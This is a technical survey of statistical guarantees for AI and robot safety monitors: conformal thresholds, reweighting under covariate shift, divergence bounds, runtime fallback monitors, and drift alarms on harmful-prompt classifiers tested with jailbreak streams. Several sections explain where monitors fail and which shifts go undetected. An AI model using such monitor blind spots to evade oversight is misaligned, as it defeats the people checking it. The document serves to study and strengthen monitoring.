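*Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing* (Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studied robots controlled by models that turn camera images and written instructions into movements. At every step, a small network computes a failure score from the model's internal activity. One method for setting the alarm threshold, the maximum-score method, calibrates on the highest score from each successful run, much as ConformalGuard calibrated on legitimate emails. This limits the share of successful runs with a false alarm but not the share of failures missed, the reverse of the flight-testing guarantee.

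Across 14 simulated experiments with a target false-alarm rate of 20%, the actual rate averaged 19.2% on familiar tasks, and the monitor caught 72.9% of failures by the time they began. On unfamiliar tasks, where the runs are not exchangeable with the calibration runs, the false-alarm rate rose to 37.2%.

Podolinsky and colleagues criticise the maximum-score method because it met its target in only 57% of the experiments on familiar tasks. But like any conformal threshold without a confidence level, it guarantees the target only on average. They prefer *Learn then Test*, which limits both kinds of error with 90% confidence. They set targets of at most 20% false alarms and at least 35% of failures caught in time, so even when the guarantee holds, the monitor can miss up to 65% of failures. The method found a threshold in seven of the 14 experiments, and all seven met both targets on familiar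 tasks. On unfamiliar tasks, five met the false-alarm target and four met the detection target.

### The cost in labelled runs

A run counts as one example however many decisions it contains. Podolinsky and colleagues used 158 to 209 labelled runs for each simulated calibration, including 92 to 120 failures. On a real robot they had only 12 to 14 successful runs per calibration, so the maximum-score method could not support a false-alarm target below about 7%. Labelling cost only about one cent per failed run because another AI model identified the start of each failure from the videos. Whether an alarm counts as being in time therefore depends on that model's labels.

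The zero-miss bound also applies to whole runs. If 29 random runs contain no missed violation, an engineer can be 95% confident that fewer than 10% of all runs contain one. Lowering that limit to 1% requires 299 runs with no missed violation. To limit the miss rate among unsafe runs instead, the engineer needs the same number of unsafe runs.

Calibrating on single decisions takes about as much labelling as calibrating on whole runs. To reach 10% through the union bound, an engineer needs a joint miss probability of at most 0.0001 per decision. Showing this takes about 30,000 independent decisions without a miss, compared with 29,000 decisions in the 29 whole runs. But the 30,000 decisions would have to come from 30,000 different runs to be safely independent.

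The result of whole-run calibration applies only to runs of the same kind and length as the calibration runs. A result for 1,000 decisions doesn't cover a run of 2,000, because the second half starts from wherever the first half ended.

### Contracts between components

A similar problem arises when each component of a system relies on the one before. An assume-guarantee contract specifies what a component guarantees and what the other components must do for that guarantee to hold. In a probabilistic contract, the guarantee holds with a stated probability.

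Bensalem and colleagues argue that agents built from language models need three layers with such contracts. Their example is a robot in a care home, told to visit three rooms and bring water to residents who need it. The first layer checks the plan against the caregiver's instructions and the home's policies. The second checks that current conditions are ones in which the robot is certified to act, and blocks a visit to a room where a clinical procedure is under way. The third keeps the robot's movements safe. If U, O and F are the events that the three layers keep their promises, the chain rule gives

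P(U and O and F) = P(U) × P(O | U) × P(F | U and O).

This is exact and doesn't assume independence, but someone has to measure the second and third layers on cases where the earlier layers succeeded. If only the separate probabilities are known, the best available guarantee is

P(U and O and F) ≥ P(U) + P(O) + P(F) − 2.

For three layers at 99% each, this lower bound is 97%. The joint probability is 97.03% if the layers are independent and 99% if they are completely dependent. If the 99% figures are the conditional probabilities in the chain rule, the joint probability is also 97.03%.

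These figures assume someone can tell when a layer has failed to meet its guarantee. If a learned classifier detects these failures with a joint miss probability of 0.5% per layer, each layer's true success probability may be only 98.5%, and the bound for the system falls to 95.5%.

Testing the layers separately can also take more tests than testing the whole system. An engineer needs 408 tests of each layer without a failure to be 95% confident in all three 99% figures together, but only 99 complete runs without a failure to have the same confidence that the whole system succeeds at least 97% of the time. Contracts are more useful when someone can prove one layer's guarantee mathematically, or test it much more easily than the full system.

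Bensalem and colleagues also give a formula that adds the probability of each pair of layers failing together to the simple lower bound. They present the result as another lower bound, but it can exceed the true probability because it leaves out the case where all three layers fail together. For three 99% layers that always fail together, it gives 100%, but the true figure is 99%. In their example, it gives 83.0%, while the complete formula gives 82.6%. The chain rule gives 85.7% for the same example. The chain rule and the complete formula are both exact, so the example's illustrative inputs must be inconsistent.

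They acknowledge that nobody can yet estimate these probabilities reliably for real agents. The steps in an agent's record depend on one another, and the uncertainty grows as layers are combined. Several layers may use the same language model and so fail together. The estimates may also stop applying when conditions or the model change, and the framework doesn't cover several agents working together. Recording once per complete run whether each layer met its guarantee would address the dependence between steps, but not the other problems. Shared failures do less harm when every layer has to succeed than when one layer is meant to catch another's mistakes.

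### Operating conditions in any order

Watson and colleagues apply the same idea to successive stretches of a run. Besides calculating failure probabilities for fixed sequences of bright and dark taxiing, they give proof rules for sequences that nobody knows in advance. Their rules use a condition φ on the probabilities of the possible starting states, and an engineer has to show two things about every 20-step segment that starts with φ true:

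- The probability of failure during the segment is at most ε.
- If no failure occurs, φ is true again at the end.

After k segments, the total failure probability is then at most

1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ.

This formula comes from the chain rule, although it has the same form as the one for independent segments. Because φ is true again after every successful segment, the next one also succeeds with probability at least 1 − ε. If the same φ and ε work for both bright and dark segments, the bound covers them in any order.

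Watson and colleagues choose a value of ε and define φ as "the next segment fails with probability at most ε under every condition". A solver checks whether successful segments preserve φ, and if they don't, the researchers try a larger ε. For bright segments alone, an ε of 1% works, so the failure probability over five segments is at most 4.9%. For any mixture of bright and dark segments, they use an ε of 30.6%, which gives a bound of 83.9% over five segments.

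They also analysed a simulated race car on tracks made of straights and turns. On tracks with only straights, ε was zero, so the car never failed in the model, however long the track. ε was 13% for tracks that also had right turns and 74% when left turns were added. Given this result, a designer could improve the car's left turns or keep it off tracks that have them.

Watson and colleagues note that these bounds are valid but not tight. The bounds also rely on measured confusion matrices and assume that the network's estimates depend only on the current state and the known operating condition. A smear on the lens that lasts the whole run could violate this assumption and make the true failure probability higher than the bound. Unless ε is zero, the bound approaches 100% as the run gets longer, so it means little without a stated number of segments.

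## Reweighting when only the mix of inputs changes

Watson and colleagues build separate confusion matrices for bright and dark taxiways. If only the mix of conditions changes, engineers can instead keep one set of labelled examples and weight each example by how common such cases are in operation, which is the standard correction for covariate shift.

### The identity behind the weights

The weight of an input x is its density ratio, w(x) = p_new(x)/p_old(x), where "old" refers to the calibration data and "new" to operation. For any quantity f(x), the average in operation is

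E_new[f(X)] = Σ p_new(x)·f(x) = Σ p_old(x)·w(x)·f(x) = E_old[w(X)·f(X)].

*Anytime PAC-Bayes for Constrained Density-Ratio Networks Under Covariate Shift* (Enabe and Provasi, 2026) proves the same identity for continuous inputs, with integrals in place of sums. The identity gives the miss rate in operation if both averages are over violations and f(x) is 1 when the classifier passes x and 0 when it flags x.

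Suppose night scenes make up 10% of the violations in a pedestrian detector's calibration set but 50% of those in operation. At its current threshold, the detector misses 2% of pedestrians by day and 20% at night.

- Unweighted miss rate: 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 20% = 3.8%
- True miss rate in operation: 0.5 × 2% + 0.5 × 20% = 11%

The weights are 0.5/0.1 = 5 for night scenes and 0.5/0.9 = 5/9 for day scenes. In a calibration set of 1,000 violations with exactly these proportions, the detector misses 18 of the 900 day scenes and 20 of the 100 night scenes, so the reweighted miss rate is

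(18 × 5/9 + 20 × 5) / (900 × 5/9 + 100 × 5) = 110/1,000 = 11%.

### The weighted threshold

Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, extended conformal calibration to weighted data. For a target miss rate α, the method works as follows:

1. Compute the weights of the n calibration violations and the weight w(x) of the new case.
2. Add up all n + 1 weights and multiply the total by α. The result is an allowance for misses.
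3. Subtract w(x) from the allowance, as if the new case were a violation that the classifier had already missed.
4. Go through the calibration violations from the lowest score upwards, subtracting each one's weight, until one no longer fits in the allowance. Its score is the threshold.
5. Flag the new case if it scores at or above the threshold. If w(x) alone exceeds the allowance, flag the case whatever its score.

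With equal weights, this is the ordinary conformal algorithm, and step 3 accounts for the "+1" in n + 1.

In the example, a 5% target gives a new night scene an allowance of 0.05 × 1,005 = 50.25, which step 3 reduces to 45.25. This allows nine missed night scenes or 81 missed day scenes. The unweighted algorithm would allow 49 misses, even if all of them were at night.

The proof resembles the unweighted one. We pool the new violation with the n calibration violations and ignore which one is new. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove in their textbook that each of the n + 1 violations is the new one with probability proportional to its weight. If the lowest-scoring violations together hold at most 5% of the total weight, the chance that the new violation is among them is therefore at most 5%.

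Step 3 means that unusual cases require more calibration violations. With a 5% target, the system automatically flags a new case unless the calibration weights add up to at least 19 times the case's own weight, w(x). The calibration weights average about 1, so a night scene with a weight of 5 requires about 95 calibration violations, compared with 19 in the unweighted method. A case with a weight of 100 requires about 1,900.

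Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on predictions of the noise from aircraft wing sections, aiming for intervals that contained the true value 90% of the time. After they shifted the mix of test cases, ordinary conformal intervals contained the true value only 82.2% of the time, compared with 90.8% for intervals weighted using the true weights.

Angelopoulos and colleagues give a version for graded losses in their paper on conformal risk control. It chooses the least cautious threshold for which

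(Σ wᵢLᵢ + w(x)·B) / (Σ wᵢ + w(x)) ≤ α,

where Lᵢ is the loss on the i-th calibration case and B is the largest possible loss. If the weights are known, the expected loss is at most α, even if the weights have no upper limit. Like the guarantee of Tibshirani and colleagues, this one is an average over calibration sets.

Two papers from 2026 extend their methods to covariate shift. *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control* (Bai and Jin, 2026) limits the harm from outputs selected as trustworthy, measured either over all cases or per selected case. If the harm is a missed violation, these two measures correspond to the joint miss probability and, roughly, the residual violation rate. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (Aldirawi, Li and Guo, 2026) handles losses that can rise as well as fall as the threshold becomes more cautious.

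### The weights must describe violations

A miss rate is a share of violations, so its weights must compare violations in operation with violations in the calibration set. Engineers can rarely estimate that ratio directly, because finding violations in operation requires labels. They can much more easily record unlabelled inputs and estimate w(x), the ratio over all inputs. By Bayes' rule, the ratio over violations is

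w_V(x) = w(x) × P_new(V | x)/P_old(V | x) × P_old(V)/P_new(V).

Under covariate shift, a given input is as likely to be a violation as before, so the first fraction is 1. The second fraction is the same for every input, and Tibshirani and colleagues note that a constant factor cancels when the method divides by the total weight. The ratio over all inputs is therefore enough, even if violations have become more common.

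The constant cancels only if the engineer divides by the total weight of the violations. Suppose pedestrians are twice as common in operation. The ratio over all inputs is then twice the ratio over violations, so the weights are 10 and 10/9. An engineer who added up the weights of the missed pedestrians and divided by 1,000, the number of calibration violations, would get 22% instead of 11%. To get the joint miss probability, the engineer should divide by the number of all calibration cases, and the base rate should then affect the answer.

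The ratio over all inputs can also be wrong if it uses only a coarse description of each input. Suppose the car starts working near bars at closing time. The share of night images rises from 10% to 20%, and pedestrians now appear in 8% of night images instead of 2%. They still appear in 2% of day images. Night scenes then make up half of all violations, as before. Weights based only on the share of night images, 2 for night and 8/9 for day, give a miss rate of 5.6%, about half the true 11%. Weights based on the whole image could account for the extra pedestrians, but they are much harder to estimate.

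The calibration violations must come from the same pool of inputs that the engineer compares with the inputs seen in operation. If the engineer instead staged pedestrians on a test track and compared those photographs with all images from the road, the photographs that look most like empty roads would get the highest weights.

### Three premises and how they fail

Reweighting first assumes that a given input is as likely to be a violation as before. Suppose a new content policy also prohibits veiled threats, and these make up 10% of violations. If a classifier misses 5% of the old kinds and 80% of veiled threats, its miss rate is now 12.5%. Reweighting can't reveal this, because the calibration set labels veiled threats as acceptable. Enabe and Provasi recorded one case in which their own bound held less often than it should, and its performance across different splits of the data closely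 followed how much the label frequencies had shifted.

The calibration set must also contain every kind of violation that can occur in operation. Suppose it has no snow scenes, but 10% of violations in operation are in snow, where the detector misses 60%. If the detector still misses 11% of the remaining day and night violations, the true miss rate is 0.9 × 11% + 0.1 × 60% = 15.9%. Reweighting still gives 11%, because the calibration set has no snow scenes to weight.

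The third premise is that the weights are known. An engineer who thinks night scenes make up 30% of violations in operation, when they really make up 50%, will calculate a miss rate of 7.4%.

Separate thresholds for visible groups, such as day and night, do not require the third premise, because they meet the target for any mix of those groups. Weights are more useful when inputs vary continuously or when some groups have too few violations to set their own threshold.

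### Effective sample size

Reweighting makes the result depend on fewer examples. A common measure of this is the effective sample size, often named after the statistician Leslie Kish:

n_eff = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²

The effective sample size for the 1,000 violations in the example is 1,000²/2,778 = 360. Tibshirani and colleagues call this formula a heuristic, and it is too optimistic here because most of the misses are among the heavily weighted night scenes. The large-sample variance formula in *Weighted conformal prediction under covariate shift* (Pournaderi, 2026) implies that the reweighted miss rate is only about as precise as one estimated from 229 violations sampled in operation.

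A few very large weights can make the reweighted estimate almost useless. Suppose cyclists at night make up one in 1,000 violations in the calibration data but one in ten in operation. A typical calibration set of 1,000 violations contains one such cyclist, with a weight of 100, and has an effective sample size of 92. The calculated miss rate is 10 percentage points higher if the detector misses that one cyclist than if it doesn't.

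There is also a 37% chance that the calibration set contains no night cyclists at all. All the weights are then equal and the effective sample size is 1,000, which looks perfect even though the data contain no information about a tenth of the violations in operation. A high effective sample size therefore doesn't prove that the calibration set is adequate, although a low one is still a useful warning.

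Pournaderi proves that the error shrinks at the usual rate, in proportion to one over the square root of the sample size, if and only if the average squared weight is finite. The largest possible weight doesn't affect whether this holds. If the average squared weight is infinite, the error shrinks more slowly as data is added. In one such case, it shrinks in proportion to one over the cube root of the sample size, so halving it takes eight times as much data instead of four.

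Reweighting whole runs can be much harder than reweighting single decisions. If the light changed independently at each of 1,000 decisions, the weight of a run would be the product of 1,000 weights. Even if night scenes rose only from 10% to 13%, the average squared weight of a run would be 1.01¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 21,000, so 21,000 labelled runs would have an effective sample size of about one. Most real runs take place entirely by day or entirely at night, and each of those needs only one weight.

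### A guarantee at a stated confidence

In *PAC Prediction Sets Under Covariate Shift*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2021) give a "probably approximately correct" (PAC) guarantee, which holds with a chosen confidence instead of on average.

Their method uses rejection sampling. It keeps each calibration example with probability w(x)/W, where W is the largest possible weight, and discards the rest. The remaining examples are independent draws from the new distribution, so the exact binomial bound applies to them. In the example, W is 5, so the method keeps all 100 night scenes and about a ninth of the 900 day scenes, about 200 in total.

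On average, n/W examples remain. To show with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 1%, an engineer needs 299 violations to remain and the classifier to catch all of them. That requires starting with about 1,500 violations if W is 5, or about 30,000 if W is 100.

Park and colleagues also allow for weights known only to within a range. They assume the worst case, in which every missed example has the highest weight in its range and every other example has the lowest. If the bound has at most a 2.5% chance of failing and the ranges have at most a 2.5% chance of being wrong, the guarantee holds with 95% confidence.

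### Estimating the weights

Engineers often estimate density ratios by training a second classifier to distinguish calibration inputs from operation inputs. If the two sets are the same size and the classifier estimates that an input came from operation with probability g, that input's estimated weight is g/(1 − g). Large weights are sensitive to small errors in g. For example, raising g from 98% to 99% raises the weight from 49 to 99.

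To get ranges instead of single estimates, Park and colleagues divide inputs into ten bins according to this classifier's output. They count the calibration and operation inputs in each bin, compute binomial intervals, and widen them to allow for variation within each bin. The widening requires an assumption about how smoothly the two distributions vary, and they leave a rigorous way to choose the allowance to future work.

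They tested the method on DomainNet, a collection of images in six styles with 345 possible labels. They calibrated on all six styles together and then tested on one at a time. For each image, the system produced a set of possible labels, and the goal was for at most 10% of these sets to omit the correct one. The following error rates are averages over 100 trials:

| Test images | No reweighting | Weighted conformal, estimated weights | Ranges of weights |
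|---|---|---|---|
| Sketches | 14.2% | 11.6% | 7.8% |
| Paintings | 15.9% | 11.3% | 7.6% |
| Infographics | 36.3% | 11.4% | 7.8% |
| Photographs | 7.9% | 8.7% | 6.8% |

With correct weights, weighted conformal prediction would have met the 10% target on average, so errors in the estimated weights probably explain the results above 10%. Using ranges kept the error below 10% for every style, but the prediction sets for infographics contained 216 of the 345 labels on average. Reweighting can't make a poor classifier informative, and the underlying classifier was wrong on 71% of infographics.

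A useful guarantee requires some assumption about the shift. Qiu, Dobriban and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2022) prove in *Prediction Sets Adaptive to Unknown Covariate Shift* that prediction sets become almost useless if their guarantee must hold for every possible covariate shift at a finite sample size. For a 5% error rate with 95% confidence, the sets would have to include almost any given answer at least 90% of the time. An alarm with a similar guarantee would presumably have to flag nearly everything. Park and colleagues avoid this result by assuming smoothness.

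Qiu and colleagues instead offer a guarantee whose confidence approaches the stated level as the sample grows. The speed of convergence depends on the error in the estimated weights multiplied by the error in the estimated chance of a mistake on each input, so a good estimate of either can partly compensate for a poor estimate of the other.

Lou and Luo (2026), in *Weighted Bayesian Conformal Prediction*, prove a related bound for finite samples. It requires weights estimated from separate data and holds with a chosen confidence. Applied to violations, it is

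miss rate in operation ≤ α + Δ_w·Δ_s + Δ_shift + η.

Here Δ_w is the average absolute error in the weights, and Δ_s is half the difference between the highest and lowest miss rates across inputs. Δ_shift measures how much the labelling has changed, and η allows for the limited sample.

If the engineer thinks 30% of violations happen at night when 50% do, Δ_w is 0.4. At the current threshold, Δ_s is half the difference between the 20% and 2% miss rates, or 9 percentage points. Their product is 3.6 percentage points, which is the difference between the true 11% and the calculated 7.4%. Enabe and Provasi also bound the error from wrong weights, but for a loss between 0 and 1 their simplest bound is Δ_w alone, or 40 percentage points here. Lou and Luo's bound is much tighter because it takes into account that wrong weights do little harm when the classifier misses similar shares of every kind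 of violation.

Engineers still can't calculate the whole bound from unlabelled data. According to Lou and Luo, calibration data can help estimate Δ_s, but Δ_w is not identifiable and estimating Δ_shift requires labels from operation. They also found that a method ignoring the shift missed its target more often as the calibration set grew, because more data narrowed its estimate around the wrong error rate.

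Pournaderi studies the common case in which engineers estimate the weights partly from the calibration inputs. For weights from a parametric model (a formula with a fixed number of unknowns), Pournaderi describes the error in large samples. Estimated weights can even give a more precise result than the true ones. Engineers who measure the uncertainty by resampling the data have to re-estimate the weights for each new sample, because keeping them fixed gives the wrong uncertainty.

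These results offer different kinds of guarantee:

| Source | Weights | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Tibshirani and colleagues | Known | On average, for any sample size |
| Angelopoulos and colleagues, conformal risk control | Known | On average, for any sample size |
| Park and colleagues | Known, or within known ranges | At a stated confidence, for any sample size |
| Lou and Luo | Estimated from separate data | At a stated confidence, with error terms that are hard to measure |
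| Qiu and colleagues | Estimated | At a stated confidence, approximately, for large samples |
| Pournaderi | Known, or estimated with a parametric model | At a stated confidence, approximately, for large samples |

### Label shift

If only the frequency of violations changes, a threshold calibrated on violations needs no weights. Weights are useful when the mix of violation types changes. For example, if images of smoke without fire rise from 20% to 40% of violations, each of those images gets a weight of 0.4/0.2 = 2, and every other violation gets 0.6/0.8 = 0.75.

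There is only one weight per class, so the weights are usually easier to estimate than a weight for every possible image. The Rogan–Gladen estimator can be used to estimate them when there are two classes. Nobody knows the new case's class, and therefore its weight, in advance. Angelopoulos and colleagues solve this in their textbook by trying each possible label in turn, and prove that the target holds on average when the weights are known. *PAC Prediction Sets Under Label Shift* (2023) adapts the method of Park and colleagues to ranges of class weights, which gives a guarantee at a stated confidence.

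If the engineer doesn't know the new mix, they can use the lowest of the separate thresholds for each kind of input, as suggested earlier for fire and smoke. This keeps the miss rate within the target for any mix of those kinds.

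## Bounds and alarms for shifts of unknown form

Reweighting works when engineers can estimate how the mix of inputs has changed and the probability of each label for a given input has stayed the same. Often they can't establish either condition. They can still assume a limit on how much operating conditions differ from the calibration data, by some chosen measure, and calculate the worst miss rate possible within that limit. They can also monitor the running system for signs of a shift.

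### Adding a distance or multiplying by a ratio

The total variation distance d between two distributions is the largest difference in probability that they give to any event. "The case is a violation and the classifier passes it" is an event, so its probability can rise by at most d:

P_new(V and pass) ≤ P_old(V and pass) + d.

*Conformal Prediction under Lévy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts* (Aolaritei, Jordan and colleagues, 2025) uses an equivalent definition of d that is easier to picture. It pairs old cases with new ones so that as many pairs as possible are identical, and d is the share of pairs that differ. A new case can be a missed violation only if the old case paired with it was also one, or if the two cases differ.

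The density-ratio cap W from earlier multiplies the old probability instead of adding to it:

P_new(V and pass) ≤ W·P_old(V and pass).

Unlike reweighting for covariate shift, both bounds also cover changes in labelling if d and W compare labelled cases rather than inputs alone.

The two bounds differ greatly for rare events. With a joint miss probability of 0.0005, a distance of 1% raises the bound to 0.0105, which is 21 times the measured value. Keeping the bound no higher than 0.001 would require a distance of at most 0.05%. A density-ratio cap of 2 also gives a bound of 0.001, but it allows distances of up to 50%.

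The total variation bound, unlike the cap, still works when operation includes entirely new kinds of cases. Suppose 0.1% of cases are now in snow, none were before, and nothing else has changed. No finite W exists, but the total variation distance is 0.1%, which gives a bound of 0.0015. Engineers can also combine the two methods. If the familiar cases become at most W times as likely and a share s of cases is entirely new, the joint miss probability is at most W·m + s, where m is the old joint miss probability.

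To bound the miss rate instead, engineers need the distance between the old and new violations. A small distance over all cases is not enough, because if 1% of cases are violations, a distance of 1% allows all of them to be replaced by a kind the classifier always misses.

### Limiting the average change

Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues study a family of measures called f-divergences, which average some function of the density ratio over the calibration data. Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Validation*, give a simple formula for the chi-squared divergence, half the average of (w − 1)², where w is the density ratio. If this is at most ρ, then

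P_new(V and pass) ≤ m + √(2ρ·m(1 − m)).

The formula follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which limits how strongly the density ratio can correlate with the misses. It is the same bound that Wachi and colleagues used for selecting among several answers, because 2ρ is the average squared density ratio minus 1.

Suppose night scenes rise from 10% to 20% of cases and nothing else changes. The density ratio is 2 at night and 8/9 by day. The table gives three measures of this shift. The last column gives the stricter target to use in calibration if the miss rate in operation must average at most 5%, assuming that the violations shift in the same way.

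| Measure | Size of the shift | Bound when m = 0.05% | Calibration target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation distance | 0.10 | 10.05% | None works |
| Chi-squared divergence | 0.056 | 0.80% | 1.3% |
| Largest density ratio | 2 | 0.10% | 2.5% |

The last bound is exact if all the misses happen at night. The others are looser because they also allow for shifts that concentrate entirely on the misses.

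Cauchois and colleagues prove that the stricter target depends only on the original target, the divergence and its assumed limit, so engineers can calculate it without modelling the data. If the real shift exceeds the limit, the guarantee weakens gradually. Like the density-ratio cap, the method can't handle the snow example, because the chi-squared divergence is infinite in that case.

### Small changes to every case

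A thin film of dirt on a lens may change every image slightly. No new image then exactly matches an old one, so the total variation distance can be 100% and the density ratio infinite, even if the classifier's scores hardly change.

Aolaritei and colleagues deal with this by using two numbers. Every case may move by up to ε, and a share ρ of cases may change in any way at all. If both describe changes in the scores of violations, and the classifier flags scores of at least t, then

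miss rate in operation ≤ P_old(score < t + ε | V) + ρ.

A violation that moved by at most ε can score below t only if it scored below t + ε before the move, and ρ accounts for the violations that moved farther. Setting ε to zero gives the total variation bound, and setting ρ to zero gives a bound based on the ∞-Wasserstein distance, which is the largest distance that any case has to move.

To meet a 5% target with ρ = 2%, an engineer with 99 calibration violations would calibrate to 3%, which sets the threshold at the third-lowest score, and then lower the threshold by ε. If ρ is 5% or more, the system has to flag everything. *When Environments Shift* (2026) uses the same two adjustments for safe planning in changed environments.

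Choosing ε is difficult when the classifier is a neural network. A change of ε in the input can change the score by up to kε, where k is the most the score can change per unit of change in the input. Small, deliberate changes to an image can completely alter a network's output, so a bound that covers all small changes may have to allow for almost any score. An engineer can instead define ε as a change in the score, but then needs evidence of how much the scores of real violations shift.

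### Where the radius comes from

All these guarantees assume that the shift is no larger than some limit, often called the radius. This limit has to come from outside the theorem.

Cauchois and colleagues cite an experiment that suggests how large it may need to be. Researchers built new test sets for two standard image collections, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, following the original procedures to try to avoid any shift. Published models' accuracy still fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by more than 11 points on ImageNet, and their error rates rose by 50% to 100%. An 11-point fall requires a total variation distance of at least 11%, and a doubled error rate requires a density ratio of at least 2 somewhere.

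Cauchois and colleagues propose choosing the radius by searching the validation data for difficult subsets. They consider subsets that contain at least some minimum share of the data, such as 10%, and make the radius large enough for the target to hold within most of them. Checking every subset is usually too slow, so they sample directions in which the data might shift. They call the method well motivated but heuristic. It can show that night scenes are harder than day scenes, but it can't reveal a problem with snow if the data include no snow scenes.

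*Not all distributional shifts are equal* (2024) criticises using one radius for changes in both inputs and labels, and obtains more efficient guarantees by treating them separately. This seems sensible when engineers have many unlabelled inputs from operation, since they can estimate the change in inputs and reserve the worst-case allowance for the change in labels.

When data drift over time, engineers can also give older examples less weight. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove in their textbook that, with weights fixed in advance, the miss rate is at most

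α + Σ wᵢ·dᵢ,

where dᵢ is the total variation distance between the full dataset and the same dataset with example i and the new case swapped. The examples can depend on each other in any way. If dᵢ is 10% for the older half of the data and 1% for the recent half, equal weights add about 5.5 percentage points to the target. Giving 90% of the weight to recent data adds about 1.9 points. But the theorem provides no way to measure dᵢ.

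### A screening test with new families

Companies that make synthetic DNA screen orders for hazardous sequences. Hasan (2026), in *CRC-Screen*, tested a screening classifier on kinds of hazard absent from its training and calibration data. He held out one of ten biological families at a time, calibrated on 51 to 58 hazards from the other families with a 5% target, and tested on 5 to 29 hazards from the held-out family.

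The classifier missed none of them. Screening only by similarity to known hazards also met the target, but it did so by flagging every acceptable order. Hasan's combined classifier raised no false alarms in nine of the ten tests and flagged one in twenty acceptable orders in the tenth.

For each family, Hasan reports a certified ceiling on the miss rate, equal to the 5% target plus an estimated total variation distance. The distances were 19% to 44%, so the ceilings were 24% to 49%. He concludes that calibration data, not algorithms, limits certifiable screening. His calibration sets can support targets down to about 2%. More data would allow lower targets but would not remove the distance term, which is much larger.

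The test results can't establish a much lower miss rate for each family. A classifier that misses 30% of hazards would still catch all five in a test of five 17% of the time. After five catches with no misses, the exact 95% upper bound on the miss rate is 45%, close to the 49% ceiling for the same family. Even after 29 catches, the bound is 9.8%. Pooling all 138 test hazards would give a bound of 2.1%, but only for a new hazard drawn from the same ten families in the same proportions, and a buyer would probably worry more about a hazard from a new family.

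The ceilings are not certificates either, because Hasan estimated the distances by sorting scores into 50 equal bins and comparing the two histograms, and he acknowledges that the result is not an upper bound. A histogram does not register a shift that moves scores only within a bin. In one of his tests the threshold was 0.598, which lies inside the bin from 0.58 to 0.60. If every hazard's score fell from 0.599 to 0.585, the histogram would not change, but the miss rate would rise from 0% to 100%.

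Small samples cause the opposite error, because two histograms of the same distribution will look different if each contains only a few cases. The largest estimated distance came from the family with the fewest test hazards and the smallest from the family with the most, so chance may explain part of the range. A valid ceiling would need an upper confidence bound on the true distance, but an unseen family has no scores from which to calculate one.

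### When the system causes the shift

A monitor that can intervene changes the data it receives. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone, 2023) studies a simulated aircraft that taxis using a neural network's estimates of its position and heading. If a monitor flags the estimates as unreliable, the aircraft brakes to a stop. The controller plans every movement so that this fallback remains available.

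A perception fault occurs when the estimate is wrong by more than 1.3 metres or 7 degrees. To calibrate the monitor, Sinha and colleagues take one alarm score from each run with a fault, at the moment the fault first occurs. With n such runs, they prove that the aircraft breaks a safety constraint with probability at most

δ + 1/(n + 1) + d.

Here δ is the chosen tolerance. The distance d compares first faults in the calibration runs with the first faults that the deployed system reaches without an earlier alarm.

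These faults can differ even in the same weather, because a different controller takes the aircraft to different positions and the camera records different images. The monitor also stops some runs before a fault happens, which changes the mix of faults in the remaining runs. Sinha and colleagues say that a tight limit on d is impossible without further assumptions.

They solve this by collecting the calibration data with the same controller and a supervisor that knows the aircraft's true position and triggers the fallback exactly when the first fault occurs. They conclude that d is zero if the environment also stays the same.

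Early alarms can still make d larger than zero. Suppose half of all faults develop gradually and trigger an early alarm, while the other half are sudden. If the monitor misses 5% of all faults, it misses 10% of the sudden ones, which are the only faults that occur without an earlier alarm. The guarantee for the whole run still holds, because the aircraft moves exactly as it would under the supervisor until the first alarm or fault. Any fault the monitor misses would also have been missed in a supervised run, so the joint miss probability can't rise even if the miss rate among the remaining faults does.

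Sinha and colleagues trained the network on 40,000 images from clear mornings and tested it in conditions that included rain, snow and darkness. They calibrated the monitor on 100 runs, and in 900 further runs its miss rate stayed within the bound at every tolerance they tried. False alarms were close to zero for tolerances as low as 5%. At a tolerance of 10%, the aircraft never left the runway, and more than 80% of the runs that the monitor stopped would otherwise have ended in failure. At an airport with different conditions, d would again be unknown.

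### Alarms for a shift in operation

Engineers who can't bound a shift in advance can try to detect it. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, tested an alarm on four classifiers that detect harmful prompts. The alarm compares the latest 100 or 200 scores with a fixed reference sample, using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic. To compute it, one finds the share of each sample at or below each score, then takes the largest difference between the two shares.

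Each test stream contained 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 prompts of a new kind, such as paraphrased harmful requests or known jailbreaks. In 86.8% of 800 tests, the alarm sounded after the change and stayed silent on a matching stream without the change. With a window of 100 scores, the average delay was about 40 prompts. If a shift raised the joint miss probability to 5%, the classifier would miss about two violations during that delay.

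Leong points out that most of the new prompts were harmful and all the reference prompts were harmless. The tests therefore show that the alarm can detect a large change in scores, but not that it can detect a loss of accuracy. The alarm would go off even if the classifier scored every harmful prompt correctly. False alarms were also 5.4 times as common on more varied traffic, unless Leong recalibrated the alarm on that traffic.

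Smaller shifts are much harder to detect. Two samples of 100 scores from the same source differ by more than 19 percentage points about 5% of the time. Reducing that margin to one point takes about 37,000 scores per sample, and a total variation distance of one point is still 20 times a joint miss probability of 0.0005. So the absence of an alarm can't justify the small radius that a rare-event claim needs.

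Leong also tried to correct the threshold after an alarm by reweighting the calibration data. For three of the four classifiers, the model that estimated the weights separated old prompts from new ones perfectly, so it gave every calibration example the lowest permitted weight. The reweighting then had no effect and produced no warning. Compressing each prompt's representation to 32 numbers helped on one type of shift, raising the share of correct prediction sets by 33 percentage points for one classifier and 20.5 for another.

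### Harmful shifts that leave no trace

Some shifts are undetectable without labels, however many inputs the engineer collects. Suppose a new content policy turns some previously acceptable texts into violations, raising the joint miss probability from 0.05% to 1%, while people keep writing the same texts and the classifier keeps giving them the same scores. Any alarm that uses only texts and scores receives the same data as it would without the new policy, so it is no more likely to sound. If its false-alarm probability is 5%, it detects the change with probability 5%.

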